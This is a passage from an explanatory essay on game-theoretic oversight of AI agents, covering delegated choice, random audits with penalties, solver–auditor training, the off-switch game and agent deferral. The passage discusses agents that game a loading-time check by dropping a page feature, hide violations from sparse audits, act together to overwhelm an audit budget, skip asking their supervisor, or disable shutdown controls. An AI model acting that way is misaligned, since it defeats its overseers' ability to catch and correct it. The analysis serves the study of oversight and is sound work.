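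Bechtel and Dughmi study search under limits, such as a cap on how many options the agent may examine. The principal first picks a fixed set of options that is within the limit and good on average. She then announces that she will accept proposals only from that set, so the agent has no reason to look elsewhere. Fixing the set in advance preserves at least 1 − 1/*e* of the value she could get by searching adaptively herself, and delegating preserves at least half of that. For a wide class of limits, she therefore keeps at least 31.6%. They also find that accepting proposals at random, with announced probabilities, helps in some particular cases but doesn't improve the worst case when the agent chooses a single option and has no limit on its search.

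A supervisor often has to approve several things at once. Bechtel and Dughmi guaranteed 1/4 for choosing sets under matroid constraints, which include limits such as "at most five changes" and "at most one change per component". *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) raises the guarantee to 1/2, the best possible, even if the agent's tastes depend on the supervisor's values in the way that is worst for the supervisor. The result assumes that the agent gains something from every extra item the supervisor accepts.

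Setting a threshold for each item separately isn't enough here. In one of the paper's examples, the agent may choose any two of three items. Two are safe and worth 1 each to the supervisor. The third is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers the safe items, so it takes both and she gets 2. If she accepts at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is worth 12, and she expects 1 + 12/4 = 4. If she knew the risky item's value and chose for herself, she would expect 4.75.

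Under some more complicated limits, a gambler who sees items one by one can't guarantee any fixed share of the prophet's winnings. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) describes how delegation avoids this problem. The agent sees every option before proposing any, so the supervisor benefits from the agent's knowledge even though the agent uses it for its own ends. An earlier mechanism guaranteed the supervisor a share of about 11%, regardless of the number of options.

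### What she has to be able to verify

These results let the supervisor ignore the search, but she still has to consider the value of what it produces. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), an annotated reading list, reports that she can't compete with doing the search herself if she can only rule kinds of option in or out, without looking at the proposal's value. The same is true if she faces a single agent and has no idea how values are distributed, because she can't tell what counts as a high standard. She may be able to learn this from repeated dealings.

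*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that may lie about its proposal's value and a supervisor who can pay to learn an option's true value. If consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple mechanisms gives her at least a third of what the best possible mechanism would. In one, she asks for a single proposal, inspects it and accepts it if it clears a threshold. In the other, she ignores the agent and takes the option with the highest average value. If all inspections cost the same, she gets at least half. The benchmark here is weaker than before, because with inspection costs no mechanism can guarantee a fixed share of what she would get if she saw every value for free.

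Inspection costs can even be a reason to delegate. Suppose one option in 1,000 is worth 100, the rest are worthless, and each inspection costs 1. Searching alone isn't worthwhile for the principal, since her first inspection would gain her only 0.1 on average. If the agent knows which option is valuable and gains from having it accepted, the agent proposes it, and the principal inspects only that option and nets 99.

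In this model, an inspection always reveals the truth. Bechtel and Dughmi similarly assume that the agent can't gain by lying, because a proposal usually comes with proof that is easy to check, such as a job applicant's CV. Armstrong and Vickers make a weaker assumption, that the outcome can be uncertain when the agent chooses as long as both sides know the same things about the chosen project. The shop example doesn't meet even this condition, because the agent has tried its change on older phones and the engineer hasn't.

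The guarantee also requires that she can safely reject proposals, because it sets the payoff from a rejection at zero. The threshold in the proof leaves her with no acceptable proposal half the time. If the shop's site is down and each rejection has a payoff of −5, her expected payoff in the uniform example with ten options falls from 0.48 to about −2. She should then lower the threshold, and in an emergency she may have to accept almost anything that works.

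The most important assumption is that no accepted option is worse than nothing. In the model this follows from verification, because she rejects anything below θ and θ is never negative. The proof uses this assumption when it credits her with at least θ whenever she accepts something. If a harmful plan can look like a good one, she knows only that the proposal appears to be worth at least θ. The proof then no longer guarantees the θ/2 term or the excess she adds to it, since the only option that clears the threshold may be harmful.

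Suppose that in the uniform example one option in 1,000 is worth −10 but looks excellent, and that the agent doesn't care which kind it proposes. With 1,000 options and a threshold of 0.9924, about 12% of accepted proposals are harmful, and her expected value is about −0.3, instead of 0.996 without the harmful options. Raising the threshold makes this worse because it excludes more of the harmless options but none of the harmful ones. Lowering it to 0.73 would raise her expected value to 0.82, and the best threshold, about 0.85, would raise it to 0.85.

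If the agent prefers the disguised options, lowering the threshold doesn't protect her. With ten options she still expects 0.72, because the search rarely finds a harmful one. With 1,000 options it finds one 63% of the time, as in the earlier blind-spot calculation, and she expects about −6, so she would do better to reject everything.

So whether fast search helps or hurts the engineer depends on how much of a proposal's value she can verify. A mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line comes close to the model, so in that case she can welcome as much search as the agent can manage. For the sixty-line change, she can verify the loading time but not everything the shop needs from the page. She could add tests or have other AI systems debate the change in front of her. Until she has a way to catch a missing discount-code box, a stricter standard for loading time may only make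 the agent more likely to remove the box.

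## The case for random checks backed by penalties

A threshold protects a supervisor only if she examines every proposal. When agents submit more than she can read, she could instead check a few at random and penalize an agent whenever she finds a violation, meaning a shortcut or anything else she has forbidden. If the penalty is heavy enough, a violation leaves the agent worse off on average, even when the chance of getting caught is small.

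Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace this idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the probability and severity of punishment. Game theorists study it with inspection games. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, describe how the field grew out of arms control in the 1960s and spread to other areas where inspections are mandatory.

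### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

The engineer's game with the coding agent is an inspection game. In general terms, let *g* be the agent's gain from an unchecked violation and *L* the agent's loss if a check catches the violation. The supervisor loses *c* each time she checks, and a check stops any harm. If a violation gets past her, she loses *D*, which is more than *c*.

| | Supervisor checks | Supervisor doesn't check |
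|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | agent 0, supervisor −*c* | agent 0, supervisor 0 |
| Agent violates | agent −*L*, supervisor −*c* | agent +*g*, supervisor −*D* |

As before, each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent. If she checks with probability *p*, this requires (1 − *p*)*g* = *pL*, so

*p* = *g*/(*g* + *L*)

If the agent violates with probability *q*, it requires *c* = *qD*, so

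*q* = *c*/*D*

The shop's numbers were *g* = 1, *L* = 4, *c* = 1 and *D* = 10, which give the earlier result of one check in five and one shortcut in ten.

In equilibrium, the penalty *L* affects only how often she checks. If she raises it from 4 to 9, she checks one proposal in ten instead of one in five, and at *L* = 99 she checks one in a hundred, but the agent still takes a shortcut one time in ten. Her expected loss also stays at 1 per proposal, the same as if she checked every one.

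A heavier penalty discourages the agent at first. But with fewer violations to find, checking is no longer worth the human's time, so she checks less until violations are as common as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point in the title of a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*, which Agarwal and colleagues cite.

Reducing violations in this game requires changing the supervisor's payoffs. Halving the cost of a check lowers the violation rate from 10% to 5%. Paying her a bonus of 10 for every violation she catches has the same effect, since *q* becomes *c*/(*D* + 10).

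The paradox also depends on her having spare capacity to check, so an overloaded supervisor has good reason to want heavier penalties. If she can check at most one proposal in ten, which is too few to deter the agent at *L* = 4, raising *L* just above 9 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 10%. Raising *L* further does not change the rate.

### How many checks a fast agent requires

Suppose the supervisor can make *K* checks while the agent takes *N* actions, and she picks the *K* at random. The audit probability is *K*/*N*, so a single violation doesn't pay if (1 − *K*/*N*)*g* is at most (*K*/*N*)*L*. Rearranged, this means

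*L*/*g* ≥ (*N* − *K*)/*K*

If a supervisor randomly checks 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions, the agent's loss from being caught misbehaving has to be at least 99 times its gain from going uncaught. If the agent gets ten times faster and the supervisor doesn't, the loss has to be at least 999 times the gain.

The table gives invented examples with 100 checks each. In its last column, every action has an independent chance of a check.

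| Actions | Audit probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed if a check finds half of violations | Chance of catching at least one of 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9 | 19 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99 | 199 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 | 9.5% |

For violations in a blind spot, no penalty is large enough, because a check never finds them.

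Sparse checks are much better at deterring many small violations than one large one. Suppose an agent can gain 100 from one large violation or 1 from each of a hundred small ones, and gains nothing from a violation that is caught. The supervisor reviews her checks in the evening and shuts the agent down if she has caught anything. If each violation has a 1% chance of being audited, the agent's loss from shutdown must be 9,900 to deter the large violation. The hundred small ones lead to shutdown with a probability of 63%, so a loss of about 156 is enough to deter them. If she instead shuts the agent down as soon as she catches a violation, a loss of 99 is enough, however many small violations the agent plans.

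She can make up for some of this by checking the more tempting actions more often. Suppose the penalty is 100, and that 50 of the 10,000 actions offer a gain of 100 while the rest offer a gain of 1. She has to check half of the 50 and about one in a hundred of the others, or roughly 124 actions. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would have to check 5,000. But an agent that has searched many plans may know that a dull-looking action is worth a lot to it, in which case she will have put that action in the wrong group.

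### What changes when the supervisor commits

An agent can't announce that it intends to break the rules, but a supervisor can announce how often she will check, which game theorists call inspector leadership. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

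Commitment also removes the penalty paradox. The engineer who committed to checking 21% of proposals had an average loss of 0.21 and saw no shortcuts. If the penalty were 9 instead of 4, checking just over 10% would be enough to deter shortcuts, and her loss would fall by about half.

Michael Maschler studied inspector leadership in 1966, in a game where the inspector has only a few inspections to spread over many periods. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends this game to agents that may violate more than once. The agent sees each inspection as it happens, so it knows how many are left. The inspector learns of a violation only if she is inspecting at the time, and the game ends when she catches one.

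For a small illustration, suppose the shop's agent works for three nights and the engineer has one check to use. The agent plans at most one violation, which brings it +1 if she doesn't check that night and −1 if she does. The solution starts from the end:

- On the third night, if she still has the check, she uses it and the agent complies. If she has already used it, the agent violates and gains 1.
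- On the second night, suppose she still has the check and uses it with probability *p*. Violating is worth 1 − 2*p* to the agent. Waiting is worth *p*, because the third night is safe only if she uses the check now. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, and the agent then expects 1/3.
- On the first night, violating is again worth 1 − 2*p*. Waiting is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)/3. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, and the agent expects 1/2.

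Altogether, the check falls on the first night with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/4 and on the third with probability 1/2.

For *m* inspections over *n* periods and a penalty *b* times the gain, von Stengel proves that the probability of inspecting now is

*p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*)

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*)*b*ᵐ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. In the example, *s*(2, 0) = 1 and *s*(3, 1) = 4, which gives 1/4. Nothing in the formula depends on how many violations the agent plans or has already got away with. The supervisor can therefore follow it without knowing what she has missed, as long as the penalty is proportional to the gain at stake.

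If she commits to this schedule, the agent's behavior changes but her checks stay the same. Suppose a caught violation harms her half as much as an uncaught one. Without commitment, the agent violates on the first night with probability 0.4, and she loses 0.8 on average. With commitment, it complies as long as she still has her check, and she loses 0.5 on average. The agent's expected payoff is 1/2 in both cases.

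Suppose the supervisor commits to a checking rate at which the agent gains as much from violating as from complying. The agent still complies in equilibrium, because otherwise the supervisor could commit to checking very slightly more often, which would make complying the better choice. Without commitment, there is no equilibrium in which the agent always complies, because the supervisor would then have no reason to check. Maschler's inspector therefore makes the commitment credible with a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify.

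Her remaining loss of 0.5 comes from the nights after she has used her check, when the agent can safely violate. She could avoid this loss by giving every night the same independent chance of a check. Because the penalty is so mild, that chance would have to be at least one half, which means at least 1.5 checks on average instead of one.

### Does the agent have to see the commitment clearly?

The usual reason for assuming that commitment works in security problems is that an attacker can watch the defender many times and learn how often she takes each action (Conitzer, 2016, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*). But such observations are never perfect. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes removes the first player's advantage.

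His argument applies to the shop. Suppose the engineer chooses between a strict policy of checking 21% of proposals and a lax policy of checking none. The agent receives a report of her choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the agent is sure she is strict, it will dismiss any report of a lax policy as an error and keep submitting sound changes. She can then save her 0.21 by being lax. So if reports are ever wrong, however rarely, she cannot be strict for certain in equilibrium.

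van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on considering only strategies without chance. Bagwell's own game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. The same is true in the shop. In equilibrium, the engineer is strict about 99.95% of the time, and the agent takes a shortcut after about 2% of the reports that she is lax. That is enough to keep her from being lax more often, and her average loss is 0.212 instead of 0.21.

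Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) reach a similar conclusion for games with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They show that, unless payoffs happen to coincide in special ways, at least one outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives when the noise is small. People don't seem to behave as Bagwell predicted either. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like his that differed in signal quality, and experienced players' behavior did not support his result.

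The effort of looking may be a more serious problem than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the second player has to spend even a little effort or money to observe the first player's choice, the payoffs are the same as if the choice were hidden. A supervisor should therefore make her checking rate visible without any effort or expense, and hard for her to change in secret.

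Speed helps her, because a fast agent sees many checks and can estimate how likely they are. After 1,600 proposals at an audit probability of about 20%, that estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The shop's fifty agents together submit that many proposals in under three days, while one slow agent might need years. She should still set the probability more than one point above the minimum, since an agent that slightly underestimates a 21% probability will think shortcuts are worthwhile. The selection must also be truly random, or the agent may learn to predict which proposals will be checked.

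### Auditing many agents on a fixed budget

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how a supervisor should commit to checks when many agents can each lie in several ways. Its motivating examples are people applying for benefits or credit, but the same calculations apply to AI agents that respond to incentives. Each applicant has a private category, such as a level of savings, and reports a category to the supervisor. Higher claims bring higher payments. The supervisor announces an audit probability for each claim, and an audit always reveals a lie. If several equilibria are possible, the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the supervisor.

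In the paper's smallest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. If the probability of an audit is *p*, a false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* and the truth is worth 1, so applicants stop lying when *p* exceeds 1/4. The supervisor's payoff per applicant jumps from about 0.25 just below that point to about 1.875 just above it. At exactly 1/4, applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie. No exact best policy exists, because for any *p* above 1/4 the supervisor can do slightly better by lowering it closer to 1/4 without reaching it.

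With more categories, the best response for everybody below some cutoff is to make whichever false claims pay best, and for everybody above it to tell the truth. This leaves few enough candidate policies for Das and colleagues to give a fast algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best one. The best policy may allow some lies if preventing them would cost more than it saves. They also find that the supervisor gains nothing by waiting to see how many people make each claim before setting the probabilities, provided that penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments.

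A heavier penalty never hurts her in this model, because she can reduce her audits in proportion and still get the same behavior. In the small example, a penalty of 8 would lower the threshold to 1/8.

A fixed budget makes it harder for her to deter lying. Suppose she has 100 audits for 600 applicants. If everyone is honest, 300 claim the higher payment and each has a one-in-three chance of an audit, so lying doesn't pay. But if everyone claims the higher payment, the chance falls to one in six and lying does pay. Both situations are equilibria. Das and colleagues prove that when the budget is too small (150 audits or fewer in this example), she can't rule out the bad equilibrium by spreading her audits differently.

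If a supervisor has many AI agents, copies of the same model may well start breaking the rules at the same time, and each one that does makes her less likely to catch the others. A checking rate that deters a single agent may be far too low to deter the whole group.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues apply inspection games to the training of language models. A solver produces an answer, and a second model, the auditor, may challenge it. The solver gets a reward *r*ₐ if its answer is acceptable or nobody audits it, and a lower one, *r*ₘ, if an audit finds it unacceptable. An unacceptable answer also brings it an extra benefit Ω, because ordinary training can favor a plausible wrong answer over admitting uncertainty. The auditor gains *C* for each catch, loses *F* for each false alarm and pays *A* for every audit. In equilibrium,

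probability of an acceptable answer = (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *F*)

probability of an audit = Ω/(*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ)

The shop's payoffs correspond to *C* = 10, *A* = 1, *F* = 0, Ω = 1 and a gap of 5 between the solver's rewards. With these values, 90% of answers are again sound and 20% are audited. Doubling the gap halves the audit rate but doesn't change the share of sound answers.

Audits deter less if they can reach the wrong verdict. Their deterrent effect then depends on the share of bad answers they condemn minus the share of good answers they condemn. A hypothetical audit that condemns 80% of bad answers and 30% of good ones deters only as well as one that condemns 50% of bad answers and no good ones.

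Each round of training shifts a model's behavior a little, rather than moving it straight to its best response. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the behavior generally doesn't settle at the mixed equilibrium. They therefore let a third program change the rewards during training, to keep the solver honest while audits stay rare. The program chooses among eight sets of rewards by Thompson sampling, which favors sets that have worked well but keeps trying those whose performance is still uncertain.

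The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test intended to make a faulty program fail, or declined. Known tests determined which programs were correct. A hallucination here means an incorrect program submitted by the solver, and the hallucination rate is the share of such programs among all samples, including those where the solver declined.

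| Training method | Hallucination rate after training |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9%. The adaptive method's result is 52% lower than the best alternative's. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the model trained with fixed rewards for correctness.

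Much of this came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward model and scored lower on the researchers' measure of overall value. But it chose well which problems to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its answers were wrong, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer every problem.

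The run with fixed default rewards shows the supervisor's side of the penalty paradox. As the solver improved, the auditor had too little to gain from looking for errors, and partway through training it left answers unchallenged 99.7% of the time. Wrong answers then went unnoticed.

These results come from one training run per method. They also provide little evidence about sparse checks, because the auditor saw every program the solver submitted and the training system used known tests to identify the wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a version closer to random inspection, in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the others, chosen after both models have acted. Some errors therefore reach the judge even if the auditor stays silent. But the researchers note that these reviews deter the solver only if the penalty is large enough and bad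 answers are more likely than good ones to be penalized.

### What a penalty can be for an AI system

A fine would not deter an agent that has no money, but a supervisor can penalize a model during training by giving it a low score. The low score changes the model so that it is less likely to repeat what it did. The supervisor can choose any score, so a penalty of 99 times the gain looks easy to arrange.

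Some training methods cancel out the size of the penalty, though. The method in the experiment generates eight answers to the same prompt and judges each by comparison with the others. The standard version subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose seven answers comply and score 0, while one violates. If nobody checks the violation, it scores 1, which becomes about +2.65. If a check catches it, it scores −99, which becomes about −2.65, the same result as a score of −1. With checks on 1% of answers, training in such groups encourages the violation 99 times for every time it discourages it, and just as strongly. No penalty is large enough to change that, so the supervisor would have to check more than half of the answers for training to discourage the violation overall.

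Retraining after a catch also works across copies of a model, because they share the same learned parameters. If she finds one copy dropping the discount-code box, she can correct them all at once. This works even if the agents don't anticipate it. It suits repeated small violations, which even sparse checks are likely to catch eventually, but it can't undo the harm from a single large violation.

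Once an agent is at work, the supervisor can take away permissions or shut it down. This deters the agent only if its choices depend on what it will be able to do later. The penalty also can't exceed what the agent still has to lose. If its remaining work is worth *V* to it, then at an audit probability of 1%, the threat of shutdown deters only violations worth less than *V*/99. An agent that has almost finished its task or is about to be replaced may have almost nothing to lose. The threat also fails if the violation itself stops the supervisor from penalizing the agent, for example by disabling the shutdown controls.

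A supervisor who uses shutdown as a penalty needs an agent that strongly prefers to keep running. That preference gives the agent a reason to comply when it expects her to catch a violation, but also a reason to hide violations and interfere with the off switch.

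## The case for agents that choose to defer

An agent has less reason to resist its supervisor if it wants whatever she wants but isn't sure what that is. It can then gain from deferral, which means choosing to ask her before acting. Deferral also lets the agent, which knows more about the proposal, decide when to ask. The engineer can't tell which of 600 changes a day deserve her attention, but an agent that has tested them might.

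### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives a reason for an agent to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it act or switch it off. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot's goal is to maximize *U* for her, so they have the same payoffs.

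Acting at once gives an expected payoff of E[*U*], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot waits, a rational human lets it act when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting gives E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Compared with the better of the two, the robot gains

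Δ = min{E[max(*U*, 0)], E[max(−*U*, 0)]}

The first term is the average benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting at once. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks that both a good and a bad result are possible.

Suppose the shop's agent has a change worth either +10 or −40 to the shop, and the engineer can tell which.

| Chance that the change is harmful | Acting at once | Waiting for a rational engineer | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
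|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.9% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The agent gains from waiting because the engineer's decision depends on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random and let the agent act with probability *p*, waiting would be worth *p*E[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to a lightning strike, which gives the agent no information about its plan.

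The last column assumes that the engineer decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the change is good or bad. In the first row, waiting is then worth 9(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 9 − 13*e*, which is more than 5 only if *e* is below 4/13. An agent that is certain its change is good does worse by deferring to a supervisor who is sometimes wrong. Refusing to defer can be reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

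In their own model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, π′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait if it is unsure and if her approval depends strongly on *U*. If her approval doesn't rise with *U* on average, the robot has no reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

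A night of testing could move the shop's agent from the first row of the table to the second, leaving it with a tenth of its incentive to ask. If its confidence is justified, the shop loses little. But if the agent tested only loading time and the shop also cares about discount codes, it will go ahead without asking when the shop would have said no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Designers can make an agent less sure than its evidence warrants, but it then makes worse choices. In the researchers' simulations, the loss from worse choices grew with the number of available actions, which is a concern for designers of agents that compare thousands of plans.

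The result also assumes that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. If each question takes engineering time worth 1 to the shop, the agent in the second row does better to act at once. The result further assumes that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what the human wants and then decide for itself.

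### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption but keep the shared payoff and a perfectly rational human. They find that the agent may then serve her best by not asking her.

In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the older version (legacy code) or the newer one (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0 to both, and running it is worth:

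| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When it asks, she knows the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the two can do without talking. An assistant that never asked would get 0.5, and two players who knew everything would get 2. Asking selectively works better than always asking because she would learn nothing about the code if the assistant asked every time.

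An agent can always defer to a rational human who knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Garber and colleagues construct counterintuitive examples in which the agent defers less when the human learns more or when the agent knows less.

In one of them, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B. The six combinations are equally likely.

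| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run code A at once and ask only about code B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, and the average is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked. The type of code is more useful to her when she knows the exact version, and the assistant can tell her the type only by asking about one and not the other. So it now runs code A on version 1.1, at a loss of 2, without giving her a chance to object.

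Limiting what the agent knows can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer, who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether her code has few, some or many bugs, it should ask unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few, so it asks less often, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Letting the agent send messages doesn't reliably help either. If the agent can tell its supervisor everything it has observed, it can always defer. But if it can send only some of its information, allowing one more possible message can turn an agent that always asks into one that hardly ever does. This limit applies when an agent has 4,000 test results and the engineer supervising it only has time for a short summary.

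These reversals also occur when the user ignores what a question implies. Giving her more information can then lower the shared payoff, so the agent might prefer to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside their examples. The agent in these cases skips questions only when doing so is better for the user, as measured by the payoff they share. This is less reassuring if that payoff leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the true payoff from running legacy code on version 2.0 is −20 instead of −1, and only she knows this. If the assistant still follows its old rule, the average payoff is (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3. If it always asked, she would refuse every time and the average would be 0.

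### The Oversight Game

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and its supervisor may not be free to check each one. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with a pretrained agent that proposes an action at every step. The agent chooses whether to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and at the same time the supervisor chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the supervisor oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

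In Overman and Bayati's model, the human supervisor cannot override an agent that acts without asking. They exclude overrides to represent settings where forced intervention is impossible or too costly. Safety therefore depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

Each player's value is its expected total payoff, with later payoffs multiplied by a discount factor γ for each period of delay. Overman and Bayati assume that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that there is a single function Φ of both players' policies such that if either player changes policy alone, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The supervisor's value is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy.

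They add an ask-burden assumption, which says that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, so she gets no separate benefit from the agent's questions. Their first theorem follows. If switching from ask to play in some situation doesn't lower the agent's value, it doesn't lower Φ. Her value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her remainder, and neither is negative, so her value doesn't fall either.

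For example, suppose playing instead of asking raises the agent's value by 3. Φ also rises by 3, and if the human saves 1 by not having to answer, she gains 4. If instead the questions taught her something worth 5 that Φ doesn't include, she would lose 2. The ask-burden assumption excludes that case.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give both players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In their second theorem, they prove that if any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the lowest expected oversight penalty, and neither player alone can lower that penalty while keeping things safe. The proof is short because both players are minimizing the same penalty. But the designer must already have listed which actions are unsafe in each situation,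 and for a sixty-line change to the checkout page, making that list may be most of the work.

The theorem also doesn't rule out worse equilibria. Consider a single step at which the proposed action is unsafe, with a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Both players get:

| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

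It is an equilibrium for the agent to ask and for her to oversee, but it is also an equilibrium for the agent to play and for her to trust. If she never oversees, asking only lowers the payoff, and if the agent never asks, overseeing only lowers it too. With these numbers, the bad equilibrium, in which the agent plays and she trusts, is easy to leave because asking becomes worthwhile as soon as she oversees more than once in 500 times. It would be much harder to leave if her time were expensive.

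In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, which uses the same penalty and costs, an agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid. The researchers then put lava at three places on its usual route without retraining it. A simulated supervisor could recognize lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so it corrected the agent with random safe moves. The agent and the supervisor learned separately when to intervene. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the share of steps on which the two intervened fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

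The second experiment used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for AI assistants that use tools. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance but doesn't say how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the "human". They trained on 114 scenarios, tested on the other 30 and repeated this ten times.

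| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The two models learned to coordinate well, but no person took part, and the scenarios assume that a risky step becomes safe whenever the agent asks and the other model oversees. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn when to involve a supervisor, but not that a human supervisor would notice what is wrong with a proposal.

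### The robot and the broken shelf

The agent needs a supervisor who will respond when it asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this can fail even though both sides want the same thing. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can tell from its sensors whether the shelf bracket is sound or about to give way, but the operator on the floor can't see this. She knows how much she values each outcome.

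| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance with a broken bracket | Chance with a sound bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |

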